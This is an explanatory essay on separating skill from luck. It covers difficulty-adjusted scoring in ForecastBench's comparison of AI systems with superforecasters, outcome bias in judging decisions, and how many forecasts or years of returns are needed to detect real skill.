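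Item response models estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Psychologists developed them for school tests, where pupils often sit different papers. In a common version, a pupil's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If her ability is one unit higher, her chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. The model gives more weight to questions that separate people well, and it can compare pupils who share only some of their questions, as long as enough other pupils connect the papers.

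*An IRT forecasting model* adapts this method to probability forecasts, putting forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty on a single scale. But a forecasting question's difficulty is less stable than an algebra question's. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* found that the estimates for tasks designed to measure forecasting ability held up reasonably well over a month, but warned that many factors could change them.

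### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, depends heavily on a correction for difficulty. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program writes the other half, called "dataset questions", from databases of prices, events and other statistics, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a given month.

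Thirty-nine superforecasters answered questions for the benchmark once, in July 2024. AI systems have gone on answering new questions ever since, so people and machines mostly have scores on different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how the organizers responded. They replaced the raw Brier score with a difficulty-adjusted score, which Murphy writes in this form:

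adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty of all questions.

The subtraction removes the effect of that question, and adding back the average makes the result look like an ordinary Brier score.

For market questions, the organizers measure difficulty by the market's squared error. If the market price implied a 95% chance on the day forecasts were due and the event didn't happen, the question's difficulty is 0.95², or about 0.90. A forecaster who said 90% has a very poor Brier score of 0.81, but after the question's difficulty is subtracted, she is 0.09 better than the market. The method removes much of the luck that affects all forecasters, as well as the difficulty anyone could have seen in advance.

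Dataset questions have no market price, so the organizers assume that each Brier score is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise, and find the effects that best fit all the scores. Suppose model A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while model B scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.35 on question 3. B's average is 0.15 worse, but B is only 0.05 worse on the question they share, so the calculation treats question 3 as harder and puts the adjusted gap at 0.05.

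A new system can be compared with the superforecasters through a series of older systems, each of which shares questions with the next. GPT-4.5, for example, had no questions in common with the superforecasters when Bastani and colleagues published their results in October 2025. An error in any of the intermediate comparisons carries through to the final one.

The last step turns the adjusted score into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √score). Perfect forecasts get 100, and always forecasting 50% gets 50. The overall score is the average of the index for market questions and the index for dataset questions.

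Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper. A reader pointed out that with only one question, the index is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained that the error doesn't affect the ranking, because taking the square root of everyone's average score leaves them in the same order.

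*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions. On the 57 of their questions that had resolved by August 2026, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Subtracting that margin from 0.0769, the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, which corresponds to a Brier Index of 75.6.

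Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works. In simulations by the organizers, which Dominus cites, rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions about how forecasters behave, so the advantage may be smaller with real forecasters.

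### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The institute said the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

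Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already complained that humans and AI systems had answered different questions, so the comparison was partly an extrapolation, and that AI developers now knew what kinds of dataset questions to expect. In July, its *Not So Fast* argued that the benchmark compared improving AI systems with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone, without their usual teams, and had hardly updated their forecasts.

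The complaint about different questions is most serious for the dataset questions, where the comparison relies on the series of older systems. On market questions, the market's error provides a common reference point, but the human forecasts cover only 57 resolved questions. No difficulty adjustment could fix the complaint about working conditions. The benchmark might accurately measure how well those 39 people forecast that July and still underestimate what a superforecaster team can do.

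Good Judgment also objected that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were largely copying market prices. ForecastBench shows many participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and Bastani and colleagues had found that some models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus checked by working out what a copier would score. These were the figures for market questions on about 11 August 2026:

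| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price shown to participants | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Saying 50% every time | 50.0 |

A score of 68 is worse than the 70.9 a participant could have got by entering the price shown on the page. The organizers' own models were barely better than a coin flip without the price, and with it they were still less accurate than the price alone. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

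Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus tested them separately because other people had singled them out before he looked at the data, and both beat the market price, by 0.0220 and 0.0173 in Brier score respectively. The margins of error are wide and overlap heavily, so Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is weak evidence that the system is better. But judging by its score, the system seems to have done more than copy a single market price, although it may have used prices from several places.

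An entry can be less accurate than the market price and still be useful, if combining the two is more accurate than using the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the company Vaticinus Research, looked for such improvements across 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found almost none from leading general-purpose language models, and far more from the superforecasters in the one round with human forecasts.

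Murphy found that even some specialized systems did not clearly beat a baseline that uses no AI. The baseline copied prices on market questions and used past frequencies on dataset questions. Its overall Brier Index was 69.9 on questions from October and November 2025, and neither the Cassi system of the time nor xAI's Grok 4.20 scored significantly higher. Murphy's own system did, scoring 73.3, but he tested it after the answers were known, filtering its search results to hide them.

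The organizers have conceded several of these points, some of which they had raised first. In their July announcement, they said that they last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. They promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. They also told Dominus that they use the price on the due date because the systems on the main leaderboard have search tools and could look up a current price.

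Giving humans and machines the same questions at the same time is the simplest way to avoid the argument about difficulty. Metaculus does this, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the professionals' lead had been 20 points. When individuals were ranked separately, professionals took the top four places. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though ForecastBench and the Metaculus series together support "equal" better than "beat".

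### When the correction is wrong

Every correction needs a model of risk or difficulty, and the model can be wrong. ForecastBench's adjustment for market questions assumes that an advantage over the market is equally hard to achieve on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was one unit worse, the average forecaster's was only about two-thirds of a unit worse, so people who answered more of the hard questions looked better than they should. The effect was much smaller among strong forecasters. After he corrected for it, the superforecasters' advantage changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

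The published index also changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecasts. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although they had made no new forecasts. Harder questions had resolved in the meantime, which raised the average difficulty that the organizers add back to every score. A reader who compared one forecaster's April score with another's August score could rank them in the wrong order.

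The choice of questions can also distort a comparison with a baseline. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds and measures how far their forecasts fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose an event happens in 10% of all worlds, but the testers pick worlds so that its probability ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. A forecaster who knows the 10% figure but not how the testers picked the worlds, and so always says 10%, will have an average error of 1/12 + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.243. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% will have an average error of 1/12, or 0.083. In the actual test, reweighting the questions to undo the selection raised the error of always saying 50% from 0.075 to 0.096. The reweighting hardly changed the average error of the 24 models or their ranking, presumably because they all answered the same questions.

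Investors face the same difficulty with alpha. If a fund's true beta is 1.2 but an analyst puts it at 1, and the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets, the mistake adds 0.2 × 6% = 1.2% a year of unearned alpha. The CFA Institute recommends checking R², the share of the variation in a fund's returns that goes with variation in the benchmark's. If R² is low, the benchmark probably describes the fund's risks poorly. A high R² suggests that the benchmark fits, but it doesn't rule out dangers that haven't yet shown up in the returns, which is why some managers can raise their Sharpe ratios by taking risks that rarely go wrong. Hospitals that adjust surgeons' death rates for how sick their patients were can likewise adjust only for the illnesses they recorded.

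None of this makes raw results a safer choice. Someone who ranks Frank above Eve on their average Brier scores is assuming that every question was equally hard, and someone who ranks Carla above Daniel is assuming that they took the same risks. Those assumptions are usually worse than a rough correction. When two candidates are close, a judge should try several reasonable corrections and see whether the same candidate stays ahead. If the order keeps changing, she can't tell from the record which of them is better.

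## The case for judging a decision by its prospects

A surgeon's death rate still depends partly on luck after it is adjusted for how sick her patients were. If a patient dies of a rare complication, the surgeon's adjusted record gets worse even if operating was clearly the right choice. People who favor judging by prospects would ignore the outcome altogether when judging a single decision.

A case from Baron and Hershey's experiments shows why. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. Without surgery he can expect ten more years, in pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and give him about fifteen years, but 8% of patients die from it. Suppose 100 such men, alike in every measurable way, choose the operation. About 92 will live and 8 will die. If outcomes decide whether a choice was good, then 92 of the men chose well and 8 chose badly, although all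 100 made the same choice with the same information. An adviser could have saved the 8 only by telling all 100 to refuse the operation, which would have been worse for the other 92.

Judging a decision by its prospects is central to decision analysis, a discipline that the engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s. Advice is useful only if someone can follow it when choosing, and nobody can follow the advice to pick whatever turns out well. Baron and Hershey remark that an outcome by itself could improve a decision only if the decision-maker were clairvoyant. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, so our verdict on it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". As early as 1662, the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld wrote that people blame someone who acted wisely for harm that came about by chance, and then "discover" a defect of character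 to explain it.

The argument assumes that the judge already knows what the decision-maker knew. If the judge does not, the outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, as Baron and Hershey accept.

### What to assess instead

In Howard's scheme, a good decision follows logically from the available options, the information, and the preferences of the person choosing. A judge can check each of these without knowing the outcome.

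For the heart patient, she would ask whether surgery and doing nothing were the only options, and whether 8% was the right figure for that hospital. She would also need to know how much he minds the pain. If he rates a successful operation at 100 and death from surgery at 0, the operation is worth 0.92 × 100 = 92 to him. He should have it if he rates ten years in pain below 92. A man who rates those years at 60 should have the operation, but a man with young children who can't bear an 8% chance of dying now might rate the same years at 95 and should refuse it. Both decisions are good, even if the person judging them would have chosen differently.

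Prospects depend on what the decision-maker could have known, so a judge can also fault someone for not finding out. But more information isn't always worth having. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women like her, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, but so do 190 of the 950 healthy women. Even after a positive result, her chance of cancer is only 40/230, or about 17%, which is still below the 20% threshold. Since the X-ray can't change the treatment and has a cost and a danger, the physician should skip it.

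The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026) gives a current version of this view, in a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials. It lists four marks of a good decision:

- The decision-maker's beliefs fit the facts ("factual competence").
- The choice fits the values of the person or organization ("value competence").
- People can carry it out in time and with the support it needs ("practicality").
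- It leaves room to change course when new information arrives ("adaptivity").

The guide also uses the poker term "resulting" for judging by outcomes, and describes the correct play as the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. This description omits the stakes, which Edwards includes. A player who can pay 20 dollars for a 30% chance at a 100-dollar pot will usually lose, but she should pay because her expected profit is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 dollars. The guide's use of practicality also needs care, because it includes whether political leaders will accept a decision, and the decision they accept most readily may not have the best prospects for the public.

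### How outcomes change people's ratings

Baron and Hershey tested whether people can ignore an outcome when they know the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The descriptions gave the probabilities, and most cases formed pairs that differed only in outcome. On average, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs, the failed one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

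The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favored the successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

The students may have suspected that a physician knew more than the description said. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man who gave up a sure 200 dollars for an 80% chance of 300. Their average rating was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the sure 200 dollars instead, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. He received 200 dollars either way, so the difference reflected the result of a gamble he had declined.

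The effect extended to predictions. Baron and Hershey asked 29 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how competent a physician would be in future, and stressed that other staff performed the operations. Physicians whose decisions turned out well got ratings 3.4 points higher, even after the researchers excluded anyone who thought outcomes were relevant. The difference is small, but it should be zero. Some people who defended using outcomes seemed to think of luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

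*The Price of Luck*, a University of Sydney working paper, describes students who acted on a similar belief. Each had 10 euros to bet on how well other students would guess five coin tosses. By default, the money was bet on students who had guessed badly in an earlier round, and 23 of the 28 were willing to pay to switch to students who had guessed well. People also overlook how often a method can succeed by chance alone. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, asked 1,387 people in China and the United States about practices such as predicting a baby's sex, where a worthless method is right about half the time. Many underestimated how often random guessing succeeds, and those who knew the rate often failed to allow for it.

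Baron and Hershey's last experiment set outcomes against good reasoning. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner who draws cards for them both, with a red card winning each person 20 dollars. One deck is half red, and the other is a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. In one version, the partner draws from the mystery deck and then switches to the half-red one. If the first card was red, switching is a mistake, because the mystery deck now has about a two-thirds chance of producing another red card, assuming every mix was equally likely beforehand. If the first card was black, that chance is about one-third, and switching is right.

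So a partner who lost both times had chosen better than one who won both times. Yet of the students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The others didn't change their minds.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reported an online repeat of the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. It was larger than in the 1988 study, perhaps because nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Neither study included people who heard no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure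 lowers them, or both.

The replication only partly supports the idea that people violate their own standards when they judge decisions by outcomes. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), which fits the original finding. But when Aiyer and colleagues asked all participants whether outcomes should count, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants were applying a standard they believed in, so a decision analyst would have to persuade them that the standard is wrong.

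Hiding the outcome wouldn't make people good judges of decisions either. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, 41 people used the same scale, from −30 to 30, to rate physicians who ordered the useless X-ray and physicians who rightly skipped it. None of the physicians went on to treat the patient.

| | She had no cancer | She had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician ordered the X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
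| Physician skipped the X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The outcome changed the ratings by 6 to 8 points. Ordering the X-ray raised them by about 20, though it was the worse decision. Ordering a test looks careful, and few people will work out that a positive result would still leave the chance of cancer at 17%. Anyone who judges by prospects has to do that calculation, or they may reward only the appearance of diligence.

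### Coaches and footballers

Baron and Hershey's participants had little at stake and were judging strangers, whereas professional coaches judge their own choices and know far more about their teams than they could learn from one result. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that American football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was so close that the result was almost no evidence of how good the team was. In the published version, they studied professional basketball and found the same pattern, even after expected losses.

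In more than 20,000 basketball games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Yet teams that won or lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a press release from BYU, the economists' university, reports a wider gap, with coaches making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. Its figures may include games with larger margins. The release also reports that, according to the economists' model, each team loses about one extra game a season because of hasty changes.

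Free throws allow a cleaner test, because a coach has no control over how many his opponents make. If they made 80% rather than 70%, he was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. The effect is tiny, but there would be none if coaches separated luck from strategy.

Some coaches may change the line-up to satisfy an owner who judges by results. The Phoenix Suns fired their coach, Earl Watson, after the team lost the first three games of a season. A coach who changes the line-up because he fears the same treatment is responding sensibly to the owner's outcome bias. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the basketball result and found the same bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

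A few centimetres can decide whether a soccer shot that hits the goalpost goes in. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the post with ones that didn't. They explain in The Conversation that 2,387 of their 13,066 shots went in, and that they matched each goal with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. The scorers had played no better than the others, but journalists gave them much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one.

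A journalist could defend the higher rating, because a goal helps the team whatever caused it. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a coach should pick players for how well they will play next. The University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page is a professor, reports that a lucky goal helped up-and-coming players most. Coaches know less about new players, so it makes sense to give new evidence more weight, but a lucky bounce is hardly evidence of how well a player will play next.

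Gauriot and Page suspect that something similar happens in science. Young Dutch researchers who narrowly won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed one, although they didn't publish more in the following years. Later funders may have taken the grant as a sign of ability. This evidence is weaker than the goalpost evidence, because a grant also brings money and contacts that could help a career in ways publication counts don't measure.

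### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which only chance prevented a failure. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that students and NASA staff rated managers whose projects had near misses much like managers whose projects had succeeded without one. People who knew about near misses also made riskier choices.

An invented example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose spacecraft develop a serious fault on 40% of careless managers' missions and 10% of careful managers' missions. Whoever the manager is, half of these faults destroy the craft and half end as near misses, purely by luck. A careless manager then has a 20% chance of a disaster and a 20% chance of a near miss, while a careful manager has a 5% chance of each. Both events are four times as likely under a careless manager, so if half of all managers are careless, either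 event should raise our estimate that this one is careless from 50% to 80%. Someone who counts the near miss as a success will instead lower the estimate to 46%.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterward. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin about hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

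### Who decides what was knowable?

To judge a decision by its prospects, we have to establish what anyone could have known at the time. The main objection is that good reasons are easy to invent afterwards, which is where people who favor results start. If the heart patient dies, his surgeon may say that the risk looked like 2%, and his family's lawyer may say that any competent surgeon would have put it at 30%.

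Even honest people misjudge how likely an outcome seemed beforehand once they know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described situations to people, told them how each had turned out, and asked what probability someone who didn't know would have given to that outcome. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who hadn't been told. This is hindsight bias, and it can make a juror think the risk of the operation was obviously higher than 8%. The same juror can easily have outcome bias too, which would make them think worse of the decision even if they accepted that the risk was 8%.

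The usual reply to the objection is that people should write down their probabilities and reasons before anyone knows the outcome. Otto's column in Amstat News recommends a decision journal for personal choices and a shared log for projects. The surgeon's entry might give the date, the options she discussed, the 8% estimate and where it came from, what the patient said about living with pain, and what would have changed her advice. Neither she nor the lawyer could then claim afterwards that her estimate had been 2% or 30%.

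An entry like this shows what she believed, but not whether the belief was reasonable. For a common operation, a reviewer can check the 8% against the hospital's figures from the time without knowing whether the patient lived. No such figures exist for a new product or a war, so the reviewer may need many estimates from the same person to tell whether that person estimates well.

A written record also does little to reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were shown the probabilities and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. The forecaster Nate Silver publicly gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* recounts that after she lost, some critics accused him and other poll analysts of ignorance or bias, even though his forecast had given her a more than one-in-four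 chance of losing. The result was much stronger evidence against forecasters who gave her a 99% chance of winning, because Silver had given her defeat nearly 29 times the probability that they had.

Hiding the outcome from the judge protects better against outcome bias. Otto describes a group of leading poker players who reviewed their difficult hands together. They had to describe the cards, the positions and the opponents' habits without saying what they had done or how the hand ended. When Annie Duke first opened with a story about bad luck, another member cut her off because nobody could learn from it. A hospital could send reviewers each patient's notes only up to the moment of decision, and mix cases of patients who died with cases of patients who lived. Successes would then get the same scrutiny as failures, which Otto also wants.

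Even insiders acting in good faith can find a decision hard to judge. Otto, who worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, recalls a model that recommended how much duck hunting to allow. In a dry year with few ducks, it unexpectedly recommended a generous season, because it gave weight to learning and a heavy harvest in a poor year would teach the managers a lot. The technical team accepted the recommendation, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. The team later learned that none of the regulators had used the full season allowed. Otto asks whether the team decided well or was lucky, and leaves the question open. The answer depends largely on whether the team had good reason to expect the regulators to hold back, which it could have recorded in a log before the season began.

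## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

We can tell from a log whether one decision was sound, but learning whether the person who made it has good judgment in general takes more cases, usually far more than people expect.

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, start from two common intuitions. One is that we can never tell whether a 60% guess about a politician's re-election was better than a 40% guess, because the election happens only once. The other is that people who estimate probabilities more accurately will do better in the long run, as some sports bettors seem to. Both can be true if differences in accuracy become visible only over many predictions.

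### Comparing two forecasters

MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities are always wrong by 0.1. Suppose every event has an even chance of happening. The perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The other always says 60%, so she scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. Her expected score is 0.26, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's, while chance moves each of her scores 0.1 above or below that expected score.

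Over 100 questions, she beats the perfect forecaster if more than 55 of the events happen, and MacKay puts the chance of that at about 16%. Over 400 questions, she needs more than 220 events to happen, and her chance falls to about 2%. Her chance falls because the effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. That effect is typically 0.1/10 = 0.01 after 100 questions, as large as her disadvantage, and half that after 400.

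Halving her error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it, because her disadvantage falls to a quarter while the effect of luck falls only to a half. Cutting her chance of winning to 2% takes (2/error)² questions, which is 100 for an error of 0.2, 1,600 for 0.05 and 10,000 for 0.02. Events with even chances require the most questions. If every event had a 10% chance and she said 20%, about 144 questions would be enough, compared with 400 for the same error at even chances.

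Since nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√N after N questions. For forecasts that typically differ by 0.1, that is at most 0.01 after 100 questions, and MacKay would want a lead of two standard deviations, or 0.02, before ruling out luck. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected lead of only 0.01 over someone who is always off by 0.1, so 100 questions will usually be too few to meet this standard.

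MacKay applied the rule to a contest his department at the University of York held for the 2010 soccer World Cup. He won, but after 64 matches he led by only 0.002 over a head of department who had taken his probabilities from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky. He thought the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within about three to five places either way.

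Betting doesn't reveal skill any faster than Brier scores do. In one of Aldous and Bruss's models, two people bet against each other at odds set by the midpoint of their probabilities, and stake more the more they disagree. Each person's profit is exactly proportional to their lead in Brier score. If one person's typical error is 0.1, the other's is 0.2, and the events have roughly even chances, it takes about 240 bets for the better forecaster's expected total profit to reach twice the standard deviation of that total.

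The Good Judgment Project needed only about 15 questions per forecaster to pick out two groups that stayed far apart for most of two years. This is consistent with the numbers above because much of the individual luck averaged out across the 100 people in each group. The groups also came from opposite ends of the ranking, and the best and worst forecasters differ far more than the best and second best.

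### Replaying a World Cup

Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, ran a similar contest online. Fifty-seven entrants, including several statistical models and an average of bookmakers' odds, forecast all 64 matches. Two of the models came first and second, with 4,650 and 4,644 points.

To find out how much luck affected the ranking, the researchers assumed that the winner's probabilities were exactly right. They used them to simulate the results of all 64 matches, scored everyone's original forecasts against those results, and repeated this 100,000 times. Even so, the winner came first in only 28% of the simulated contests. When they instead assumed that the third-placed entry, the bookmakers' average, was exactly right, that entry came first only 6% of the time.

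They then simulated longer contests by drawing matches repeatedly from the original 64. With perfect forecasts, the actual winner needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups of that size, for a 95% chance of coming first. The bookmakers' average needed about 1,024, or sixteen World Cups, probably because other entrants' forecasts were closer to it. First place is also harder to win against 56 rivals than against one.

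Inácio and colleagues also tested copying whoever was leading the contest before each match. This strategy finished 40th of 71, counting the other artificial strategies, while averaging the forecasts of the top 20 entrants finished 17th. Luck also affected these placings, since they come from a single tournament, but they are what we would expect if the early leaders were mostly lucky.

### How long investors have to wait

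An investor can do a similar calculation with a fund's returns. The usual test divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of one year's excess return divided by the square root of the number of years. The result is a t-statistic, and it is roughly

t = yearly Sharpe ratio × √years.

Researchers often ask for a t-statistic of 2. A fund whose true average excess return was zero would get a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

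If a fund's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, its expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years. With a ratio of 0.3, it takes 44 years. The index fund in the earlier example of Carla and Daniel had a ratio of 0.4, so it would take 25 years to show that even the whole market beats safe assets. Using monthly returns doesn't help, because having twelve times as many returns raises the t-statistic by a factor of √12, but the monthly Sharpe ratio is smaller by the same factor.

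Beating safe assets is also an easy test for someone who charges a stock-picker's fee. To test whether Daniel adds anything to an index fund, we divide his alpha by the standard deviation of the part of his return that the market doesn't explain. His alpha was 2% a year and that standard deviation is 4%, so his ratio is 0.5 and the test takes 16 years. In the version of the example where he owned only a handful of stocks, the standard deviation would be about 20%, and detecting the same alpha would take 400 years.

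Even 16 years is optimistic, because an expected t-statistic of 2 means about half of all managers as good as Daniel will still fall short of 2. He would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

The formula also assumes that returns in different years are independent. If good years tend to follow good years, with a correlation of 0.2 between one year and the next, it takes about 24 years instead of 16. Forecasters have the same problem when their questions are related, like the mpox questions on Metaculus.

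The least realistic assumption may be that skill stays constant. Suppose Daniel has a real advantage for eight years, then loses it when his best analyst leaves. His expected t-statistic climbs to 1.4 by the eighth year and falls to 1.0 by the sixteenth. He was skilled for half his career, but anyone who insisted on a t-statistic of 2 would probably never be convinced of it.

If only 5% of managers are as good as Daniel and the rest have no skill, passing the test with a t-statistic of exactly 2 after 16 years raises a manager's chance of being skilled from 5% to 28%, not to 95%. Ten straight winning years raised it almost as much in the earlier example.

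### Comparing a score with the forecaster's own expectations

The tests so far compare a forecaster with someone else. A writer at Metaculus suggests comparing her actual score with the score she would expect if her own probabilities were correct. If an event has the probability q that she gives it, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 100 questions and 80 of the events happen. If her probabilities were right, her expected Brier score would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard deviation of her average score would be 0.8 × 0.3/√100 = 0.024, by MacKay's formula for the luck in a Brier score. Her actual score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is more than three standard deviations above 0.09, so she is almost certainly overconfident.

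This test can detect overconfidence much faster than a comparison with another forecaster. If the true chance of every event is 80% and she says 90%, the expected gap between her actual score and the score she expects reaches two standard deviations after about 36 questions. Her expected disadvantage against a perfect forecaster takes 256 questions to reach two standard deviations. Saying 90% instead of 80% makes her actual score only 0.01 worse on average, but it lowers the score she expects by 0.07.

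In the Metaculus writer's simulations, forecasters scored worse than they expected when they were overconfident and better than they expected when they were underconfident. Random errors affected their actual scores more than their expected scores.

The test ignores resolution, a serious flaw that the writer points out. Someone who always says 50% expects a score of 0.25 and gets exactly 0.25, so he passes without knowing anything. The earlier forecaster who said 30% every day, and was perfectly calibrated, would pass too. The test is useful for finding out what is wrong with a forecaster's probabilities, but nobody should choose or pay forecasters by it.

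### Professionals and AI bots on Metaculus

Since 2024, Metaculus has repeatedly compared its team of professionals with a team of the best AI bots. It measures the gap in points, each a hundredth of a unit of log score. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means one team gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher on average, such as 61% where the other team gave 50%.

The figures for 2024, 2025 and spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and Wilson reports the latest gap. A negative number would mean the bots were ahead.

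| Tournament | Professionals' lead, points per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's p-value. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance 93.5% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, since either could be several points better. Metaculus gave the same warning about its spring result.

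The professionals and bots had 93 scored questions in common in the second quarter of 2025, which was more than enough to establish a 20-point lead. They had 99 in common in spring 2026, too few to establish a lead of 1.25 points. If questions stay as noisy as they were that spring, confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take about 20,000 questions, or about 200 tournaments, and the bots would change long before then.

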